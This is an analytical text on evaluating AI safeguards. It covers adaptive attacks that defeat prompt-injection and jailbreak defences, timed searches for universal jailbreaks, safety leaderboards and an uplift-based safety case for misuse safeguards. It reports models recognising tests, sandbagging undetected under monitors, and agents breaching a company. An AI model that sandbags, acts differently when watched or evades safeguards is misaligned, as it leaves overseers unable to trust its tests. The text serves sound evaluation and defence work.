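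Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of situations it takes for real and in none it recognises as tests. If it recognises 70% of its tests, its developer will see misconduct in only 3% of them, the same rate as for a model that really did misbehave 3% of the time. Tests can also overstate misconduct, if a model attacks simulated targets because it has worked out that they are not real. AISI named models' awareness of being tested as the main limitation of its own results.

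Capability tests also depend on the model's behaviour, since they assume that it is trying to do well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, and has not reported that it does so unprompted. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model can underperform undetected. American analysts had a similar problem in 1960, when they could not estimate the number of Soviet missiles without making assumptions about Soviet intentions.

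OpenAI has since stopped assuming that a model in training will cooperate. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each further stage of use. It also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model could deliberately do badly at this task and leave gaps undiscovered, so OpenAI also needs people, or models it has better reason to trust, to make the same attempt.

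## Language-model safeguards tested by attackers who adapt

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer relies on safeguards to prevent misuse of that capability. Researchers have usually tested such safeguards against lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one, and most failed more than 90% of the time. The study did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. Breaking a safeguard can take anywhere from minutes to most of an expert's working day.

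### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and static tests

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system give help its safeguards should refuse. The attacker is the user, who wants something the developer intends to withhold, such as instructions for a weapon, and the threat is mainly to the public. A prompt injection mainly threatens the user. Someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or calendar entry, hoping that the user's AI assistant will read and obey them, for instance by forwarding private files.

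In a static test, a researcher collects attacks that worked on earlier models, runs them against the new defence and reports how many succeed. Some researchers also ran programs that generate attacks, but they usually used existing programs, gave them little computing power and did not adapt them to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues think this left the testing of language models worse than the testing of image recognition was ten years earlier. Image-recognition researchers had seen one published defence after another fail against small variations on known attacks. They also had programs that reliably found images to fool a classifier and needed little computation, so anyone could run a strong test. Attack programs for language models are slow, hard to tune and need a lot of computation, and skilled people often do better by trial and error.

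### Twelve defences and four families of attack

Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that dates to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues adopted it and described three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker can see everything inside the model, including its parameters, the numbers set by training. At the middle level, he can only send inputs, but he sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. At the lowest level, he sees only the answer, as an ordinary customer does.

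The researchers used four families of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red-teaming. For each defence, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work.

Three of the 12 defences change only the instructions the model receives. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text, and RPO adds a passage that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks. In static tests of the first two, as few as 1% of attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against those two and up to 98% against RPO.

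Another three defences retrain the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign failed 2% of the time in a static test and 96% of the time against an adaptive attacker. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed every time against an adaptive attacker.

Four more safeguards are filters, separate programs that inspect text and block whatever resembles an attack. Three failed at least 90% of the time when they protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

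The last two defenses depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the word. The attackers got past it in every case. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags an attack if the assistant takes the same actions again. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when designed without knowledge of MELON, and 95% of the time when designed with full knowledge of it. Its inventors had published the method, so a serious attacker would have had that knowledge.

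### What the base model contributes

Nasr and colleagues ran many of these tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker tries to hijack an assistant. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with two models behind the defence. Its last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attacks | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed |
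|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A researcher could therefore have added any of these defences, run the same attacks and reported perfect protection, although the defence had contributed nothing. An adaptive attacker hijacked the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

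The jump from 1% to over 95% also needs careful interpretation, because the 1% appears to come from a test of Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of static attacks only from 30% to 28%, so even a static test would have shown that it did little there.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on instructions add no protection. That fits the results for Gemini but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the automated search ran once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs.

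Two of the filters somewhat reduced attackers' success rate on Gemini, but they also blocked so much harmless text that the assistant completed about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Five hundred human attackers

More than 500 people joined a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They attacked assistants in 40 challenges without knowing which ones had a defence, and at least one person beat every challenge. The automated search, with up to 800 tries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the contestants attempted. The best contestant succeeded in 75%, and two others who attempted all 29 did worse than the search.

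A system open to the public faces whichever attacker is best at breaking it, so the collective result is the relevant one for a defender, but it doesn't show how often people failed. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. Someone still got through, so MELON made no difference to the collective result, but each success took nearly 30 times as many submissions on average.

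Such comparisons are unreliable, however. In another challenge, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The people who attempted the two versions probably differed in skill or practice, since the filter is unlikely to have made the assistant easier to fool.

### Why a fixed list flatters the defence

A fixed list of attacks is a sample of what past attackers did. Each attack is on the list because it once worked, usually on a model that has since been replaced, and developers have had time to study it. Some developers have trained a defence on such attacks and then tested it on the list. If every listed attack fails, the rule of three bounds the success rate only for further attacks from the same source.

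A second problem is that averaging over the list understates the risk from an attacker who can keep using whichever jailbreak works. Suppose a safeguard stops 990 of 1,000 listed jailbreaks, so its developer reports a failure rate of 1%. An attacker who tries the whole list finds ten that work. If one of them is universal, meaning that it works across a wide range of harmful requests, he can use it for most of what he wants to ask.

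Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the successful automated attacks, so known methods were enough once attackers adapted them to the defence. Spammers can likewise adapt their messages to get past a filter trained only on old mail.

Training a model on attacks can give it real protection if the trainer keeps generating new attacks against it as it learns. Researchers showed this for image recognition, and the spam filter of 2004 applied a similar idea when it calculated the sender's best reply. This training protects only against the kinds of attack the trainer thought to generate.

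The choice of attacks matters just as much when the defence is a monitor watching an AI system for misconduct. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study showing that this choice can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable.

Fixed lists of attacks are still useful for checking that old vulnerabilities have not returned. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

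### What the 12 failures leave open

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, rather than how hard it was to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. Cryptographers apply the same standard to their codes, and good codes meet it. But many people who might misuse an AI model have neither a cluster nor the skill to use one.

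Some of the attackers also had information that someone who plants instructions in a stranger's email normally wouldn't have. The search program received the filters' confidence scores, and contestants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it worked.

The success rates do not show which defences are stronger, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test, and those tests differ in their tasks, base models and definitions of success. The attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase to defeat StruQ, but had to make an assistant carry out an unwanted action to defeat the AgentDojo defences.

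Nasr and colleagues also left out a promising design in which the assistant settles its plan of action before it reads any outside text, so hidden instructions can't change which actions it takes. They skipped such systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Like the secret key that protected Alice's message from Eve, this design removes the attacker's opportunity instead of trying to recognise him. It works only for tasks that the assistant can plan in advance, which rules out a request such as "read my email and do whatever my manager asks".

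According to Nasr and colleagues, no experiment can prove a defence robust. A tester can only show that their best efforts to break it failed. The value of any attempt, failed or successful, therefore depends on how hard the tester tried.

### Measuring the effort

Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools, because anyone with enough time can open a safe. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, similarly judges AI safeguards by how long they resist expert attackers. The institute's red team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as they would have without safeguards.

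The time an expert needed to find and apply a universal jailbreak nevertheless rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The expert used an already public weakness against the first model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

The estimate of a 40-fold increase is imprecise because the length of a search depends partly on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a single search that takes seven hours is compatible with a true average between two hours and more than 11 days of continuous work. With one timed search per model, the 95% range for the increase runs from almost no change to about 1,600-fold. There is stronger evidence that the second model was harder to break, since the publicly known attack was enough for the first model but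 not for the second.

Both searches concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

Other areas are less well protected than biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies can block dangerous biology more firmly because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about it. Cybersecurity is harder because someone who asks how to exploit a flaw may be responsible for fixing it.

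More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack contest, UK AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the differences to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

### Closed models in 2026

The institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute found one for cyber misuse of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours and could not verify OpenAI's final fix. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over several steps. Six hours is slightly less than the seven in the earlier test, but the tests covered different kinds of misuse, so the difference does not show that safeguards got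 worse.

The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's account of OpenAI's system card, says the jailbreaks did not seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute had reported, but the institute expected more to turn up.

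FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three other leading models after launch, and got a more reassuring result for two of the four. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

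| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. They also depend heavily on skill. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an attacker with the same experience would need about a twelfth as many trials as one choosing at random. The true number of successful jailbreaks may be higher, because the automated graders missed about 24% of them in a human-checked sample.

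The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol need not conflict with the institute's findings, because OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks by the time of the test. Timm and colleagues also deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which cost too much to run on this scale. They describe their test as a minimum standard. A safeguard that fails it is weak, but passing shows only that the safeguard resists common attacks in fixed form.

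OpenAI reports a further improvement with its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by a factor of nearly five, from 41% to 8.5%. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the set, and the result does not show how long an expert would need to find a jailbreak outside it.

An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can turn to another company's model, such as Grok 4.5, much as a terrorist may switch to a different biological agent once a government has stockpiled a vaccine. The attacker only has to break the easiest model capable of the task, so strong safeguards on one model help only to the extent that the alternatives are less capable or equally hard to break.

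### Models that anyone can download

Bypassing the safeguards of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often takes almost no effort. The person running the model can switch off any filters, and UK AISI notes that basic techniques remove the model's refusal training with few resources. The developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write harmful test questions. They also chose open-weight models to rate the questions because closed models often refused to.

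In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safeguard on the most capable closed model may therefore keep a given cyber skill from attackers for only about half a year. The institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to find and repair flaws before attackers are able to find them.

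Developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on this method for protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. It found the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", so further training might restore the missing ability.

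### How a costly attack becomes cheap

Seven hours is the time the first person spends finding a jailbreak. If that person publishes it and 1,000 people copy it, the search averages about 25 seconds per person. The institute's comparison already includes this effect. Its expert broke the first model in 10 minutes because someone else had found the weakness and published it, after an unrecorded amount of work. The second model might also have been broken in 10 minutes if its jailbreak had already been online.

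Automation also reduces the effort needed to break a safeguard. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had defeated a safeguard that more than 3,700 hours of human testing had fully broken only once. An estimate of the expert hours needed to break a safeguard can therefore become outdated even if the safeguard stays the same.

Defenders can also automate the search for attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It planned to keep searching after launch, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that people reported. According to OpenAI, more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute had earlier led to product repairs, changes in policy enforcement and further training of its filters.

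The speed of such repairs can matter as much as the difficulty of the search. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak and starts looking for the next one only after the developer has fixed the last. The expert has a working jailbreak 96% of the time if each fix takes a week, but only 12.5% of the time if each fix takes an hour. If fixes still took a week, the developer would have to make the search last 1,176 hours to achieve the same reduction.

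A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. It will soon learn of one that thousands of people share online, but an attacker who tells nobody and asks only a few questions may be able to keep using his for months. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it had designed its safeguards to make prohibited activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable". The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak measures only the difficulty. A test on an account that the developer has agreed not to ban may show nothing about the chance of being caught.

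## A safety case for safeguards against misuse

To judge how much harm a safeguard prevents, a developer also has to estimate how many people will attempt harm, how long they will keep trying and how far they would get without the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could combine these estimates into one argument.

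A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer starts with a broad claim, such as that a reactor is safe to run, and divides it into narrower claims until there is evidence for each. Engineers are supposed to keep the case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

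### Arguing from inability and arguing from safeguards

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for applying this argument to cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model might increase risk, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technically minded person with no security training might use the model to find and exploit flaws in a power company's software. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for this work and shows that the model can't raise such a person's performance to that of a trained beginner.

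The developer tests the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The template also includes "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim, such as the test tasks being harder than real attacks. The developer can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so it also has to watch for new ones after release and revise the case if they appear.

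Once a model passes tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer can't use an inability argument and has to argue instead that the model could help an attacker but safeguards make that help too hard to get. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument. It needs a wartime risk model because attackers will look for gaps in the safeguards. An inability argument doesn't depend on how attackers respond to safeguards, although it assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the tests.

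### What the developer has to show

Clymer and colleagues built their case on five steps from *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the British institute AISI had published three months earlier. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to check it.

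The main claim in the example is that an AI assistant does not increase expected harm above a threshold, T. The developer supports it with three narrower claims:

- The assistant can push risk above T only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, that help will not push risk above T.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

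A "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm.

The claim about novices would be hard to defend for cyberattacks in 2026, after the espionage campaign that used Claude and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A developer would need separate arguments about skilled attackers and about the model's own conduct, and the combined risk would have to stay acceptable.

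### How testers measure the cost of evasion

The hypothetical developer trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, and bans those who keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the model and filters every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of causing harm. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards, so that the team can't tune the safeguards to the test. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer the requests. Its members can reword requests, split them up, start with the easiest ones and buy jailbreaks on the black market. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. Each tester's results form an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests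 the assistant has fulfilled for that tester after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. The developer records when it would have banned a tester and adds the time a novice would need to open another account. For example, four such bans at three days per new account would add 12 days to the tester's total. A second red team measures how long it takes to open a new account, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

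The testers also need a reason to succeed. Employees who own shares in the company may not want to find a flaw that delays a launch. In the example, the company hires contractors who own no shares, pays them a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It also opens the test to the public and pays those participants only for successful attacks.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

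The uplift model needs two more estimates. A time-cost curve gives the probability that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of work. A willingness-to-pay distribution shows how much time, rather than money, different attackers will spend before giving up.

Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a success, f(t) the share of attackers who invest time t, and p(t) their chance of success. If attackers fall into a few groups, the expected harm per year is

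R = a × D × Σ f(t) × p(t).

Clymer and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum, because time can take any value. The uplift is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm without it:

U = R(guarded) − R(none).

The paper's printed formula for R(none) uses the success curve for the unguarded model. This must be a mistake, because the definition requires the success curve without the assistant.

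The developer works out the guarded curve from the unguarded one by adding the time spent on evasion. If a novice makes Q requests a week and needs time E(r) to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p(guarded) at time r/Q + E(r) = p(unguarded) at time r/Q.

Suppose an adversary makes five requests a week to an unguarded model, so 20 requests take four weeks. If evading the safeguards takes two extra working days per request, they add 40 working days, or eight weeks, and the same 20 requests take 12 weeks.

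### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each success does one unit of harm. Safeguards triple the time needed, as in the calculation above. The last row of the table gives the expected harm per year.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0 | 0.1% | About 0 |
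| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 36 weeks | 20% | 0.8% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected harm | | 0.175 | 1.35 | 0.23 |

For the unguarded model, the calculation is 100 × (0.5 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%) = 1.35. Its uplift is 1.35 − 0.175, or 1.175. The guarded model's uplift is 0.23 − 0.175, or 0.055, so the safeguards remove about 95% of the added harm. With a threshold of 0.1, the developer could release the guarded model but not the unguarded one. If the developer used the formula as printed, it would get an uplift of 0.23 − 1.35 = −1.12, which would mean that releasing the model prevented more than one unit of harm a year.

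If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the uplift returns to 1.175. If the news also doubles the number of attempts, expected harm rises to 2.70. The extra people would not have tried without the model, so the baseline stays at 0.175 and the uplift is 2.525.

The uplift of 0.055 is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If attackers who invest 36 weeks without AI succeed 0.6% of the time instead of 0.8%, the baseline falls to 0.135 and the uplift rises to 0.095. Experts are unlikely to know the success rate that precisely, given how far they overestimated novices in the 2025 laboratory trial.

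Goemans and colleagues had avoided a numerical threshold because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that a numerical threshold set in advance lets a developer make release decisions openly. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having none. A developer could reasonably use it to find out which inputs matter most, but shouldn't release an AI model because the toy model's estimate was 0.055 and the limit was 0.1.

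### Why the first jailbreak is not enough

The example assumes that getting each request past the safeguards takes the same effort. A universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort to find and almost none to reuse. Suppose a novice needs eight weeks to find one, and it then works on every request. His first 20 requests still take 12 weeks, so a red team that stopped there couldn't tell this safeguard from the one in the example. But an attacker with 36 weeks now has 28 weeks of unguarded help, which gives him a success rate of about 3.7% if the rate rises steadily between the figures in the table. The uplift is then 0.59, more than ten times the earlier figure.

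UK AISI needed more than seven hours to break the stronger of two models it compared in 2025. If a novice took ten times as long and his jailbreak kept working, the same calculation would give an uplift of about 1.04 in the example, or 88% of the uplift with no safeguards, because seventy hours is a small part of a 36-week project.

This result changes if the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day. If each new search takes another 70 hours, the novice then spends nearly nine working days searching for every day of progress. He would do better without the model, but the formula assumes that he keeps using it, so it would give a negative uplift. The developer should use the novice's success rate without AI whenever it is higher than his rate with the model, so that the uplift can't fall below zero.

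### Can the assumptions be made conservative?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". A conservative assumption errs toward overestimating the risk. The developer can make assumptions about the red team conservative fairly easily, by hiring better testers and giving them more time, but assumptions about how many people will attack and what they will do are harder to make conservative.

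The risk model assumes the same number of attempts with or without the assistant. But even a guarded assistant might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If it doubled the attempts to 200, expected harm would be 0.46 and the uplift 0.285. A cautious expert who entered 200 for a in the formula would get an uplift of only 0.11, because that also doubles the baseline. To reach 0.285 this way, the expert would have to enter about 520 attempts. Using a separate number for each scenario would be better, but the developer would still have to guess how many people the assistant will attract. Brown and Cox's objection to expert estimates of terrorists' choices applies to that guess too.

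The formula also assumes that the assistant doesn't change how long people persist. If the assistant encouraged everyone who would have given up after four weeks to continue for 12, the uplift would be 0.105, nearly double. But repeated refusals might make people give up sooner.

The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the attempts are independent. But those probabilities have to include the chance that one published jailbreak helps everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a jailbreak appears and works all year. The expected uplift is then 0.9 × 0.055 + 0.1 × 1.175 = 0.167, which is about three times the original figure and above the threshold of 0.1. Testers who work separately and never share what they find would miss this shared risk.

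Independence also affects how bad a single year can be. If the jailbreak appears, about 13 attackers in every 1,000 succeed instead of two, possibly all within a few months. Hospitals or emergency services that could cope with one attack might not cope with several. The expected harm doesn't reflect this, because D is an average per success.

The least realistic assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model has safeguards. Clymer and colleagues compensate by letting testers start with the easiest requests, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. But testers get credit only for answers from the assistant, while an attacker can look elsewhere for whatever the assistant refuses to provide.

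Suppose four of the 20 requests in the example account for all eight weeks of evasion. If a novice can find those four answers within a week, in a library or from another company's model, he needs five weeks instead of 12 to make the same progress. The developer could allow for this by testing the assistant together with other sources, or by assuming that the attacker already has the answers that are easiest to find elsewhere.

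A developer will report a smaller uplift if its baseline, the risk without its own assistant, includes other companies' models. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without safeguards. Each could say that its own model adds no harm because the other already provides the same help, yet together the models add 1.175 units of harm a year. A developer should therefore report the uplift both with and without its competitors' models in the baseline.

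The safety case also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That evidence is out of date, because OpenAI found in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without its monitors detecting it. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model is unlikely to have goals that lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and this argument does not depend on the model's abilities.

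Making every assumption conservative can greatly inflate a risk estimate. If an assessor doubles each of five inputs that multiply together, the estimate becomes 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. An assessor can avoid this by publishing a best estimate alongside a cautious one and showing which inputs account for most of the gap.

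### Testing after release and the month for repairs

Many more people look for jailbreaks once a model is public. Suppose a red team works 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the rate of finding one could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. Users who then spend 10,000 hours trying could find about 30, even if they are no better at it than the testers.

The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to the jailbreaks circulating online. If the team's results suggest that risk will exceed T, it improves the safeguards within a month or restricts access. The developer has to act before risk exceeds T, so it relies on a forecast.

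Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it was short enough. In the simulation, novices start attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because most attackers still had a lot of work to do.

For instance, suppose one attacker in the example is 18 weeks into a 36-week attempt when the jailbreak appears. The safeguards have tripled the time he needs, so he has made six weeks' worth of progress. If nobody fixes the jailbreak, he works at full speed for the remaining 18 weeks and finishes with 24 weeks' worth, which gives him about a 3% chance of success. If the developer fixes it after four weeks, he finishes with about 14.7 weeks' worth and a 1.4% chance. Without the jailbreak, his chance would have been 1%.

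This calculation assumes that he keeps making five requests a week. Once he has a working jailbreak, he could instead ask all his remaining questions in a day or two and save the answers. Cutting off his access a month later would then make little difference. The correction period protects best against work in which each question depends on the result of the last, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment, and less against someone who mainly needs a set of instructions.

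A month is also too long for harm that takes days. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only hours to break into a simulated company network. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. A developer can't rely on repairs in these cases, so it has to either count all the harm that could happen before it reacts or limit the dangerous capability to vetted users from the start. Others can reduce the damage by fixing flaws in power stations and hospitals before attackers find them. These measures lower D or the chance of success in the uplift model, and they also work against attackers who don't use AI.

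### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a company can withdraw a model. Three days after the model's release on 9 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

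The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the order was reportedly a response to a jailbreak that Amazon had found. The jailbreak let Fable 5 search for security flaws, which the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. In terms of the uplift model, the company was claiming that the baseline was already high. The government's letter did not detail its concern, so outsiders could not tell whether the two sides disagreed about the jailbreak or about how much risk to accept.

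Anthropic trained a new filter to block these requests, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The company asked for a shared industry framework for judging the severity of jailbreaks. An agreed limit on uplift could serve that purpose. A developer could then keep a model in use while fixing a narrow jailbreak, and fully suspend it only if a jailbreak gave many attackers serious help.

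The episode is evidence that a developer can restrict access within a month. But a government forced this suspension, so it doesn't show that a company would withdraw a profitable model because of its own forecast. A safety case should therefore specify who has the authority to make that decision.

### Designing an assessment

An assessor should first describe attackers by their skills, money, time and access. "Terrorists" is too vague, because it could mean a student with $5,000 or a group with a laboratory. Specifying resources also lets readers compare results from different tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. The novice in the safety case may have up to $30,000, so this result doesn't show that he couldn't afford one, although he would also need software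 as good as FAR.AI's.

The testers should be able to change their attacks in response to what the safeguards do. FAR.AI's tests did not include such adaptive attacks, but Timm and colleagues plan to add them in later versions. Automated attackers make larger tests practical. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four families of automated attack against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An assessor who uses automated attackers should still give skilled people time to try attacks the programs can't.

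The tests also need to cover several routes to harm, with separate results for each. Timm and colleagues found that experts built ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four fields they tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. An assessor who had tested only biology would have reported that the safeguards had greatly improved.

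Results should include the effort spent and the uncertainty. FAR.AI does this by giving a range for its counts and a minimum cost where it found no jailbreak. For example, the 63 successes in 1,000 random combinations for Grok 4.5 are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 8%. This range accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the automated graders. In a sample that people checked, the graders missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11% in cybersecurity. Finding no jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, even after the same number of trials.

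The assessor should also state in advance which events would invalidate the result and which estimate each one would change. A developer could use a table like this one for the invented example.

| Event | Estimate to revise |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | Time needed for evasion |
| Repairs take a week instead of a day | Time needed for evasion |
| New tools make the model more capable | Success with the unguarded model |
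| A rival releases an equally capable open-weight model | Success without the assistant |
| Blocked requests suddenly increase | Number of attempts |
| Attackers find a faster route to harm | Success rates and the time allowed for repairs |

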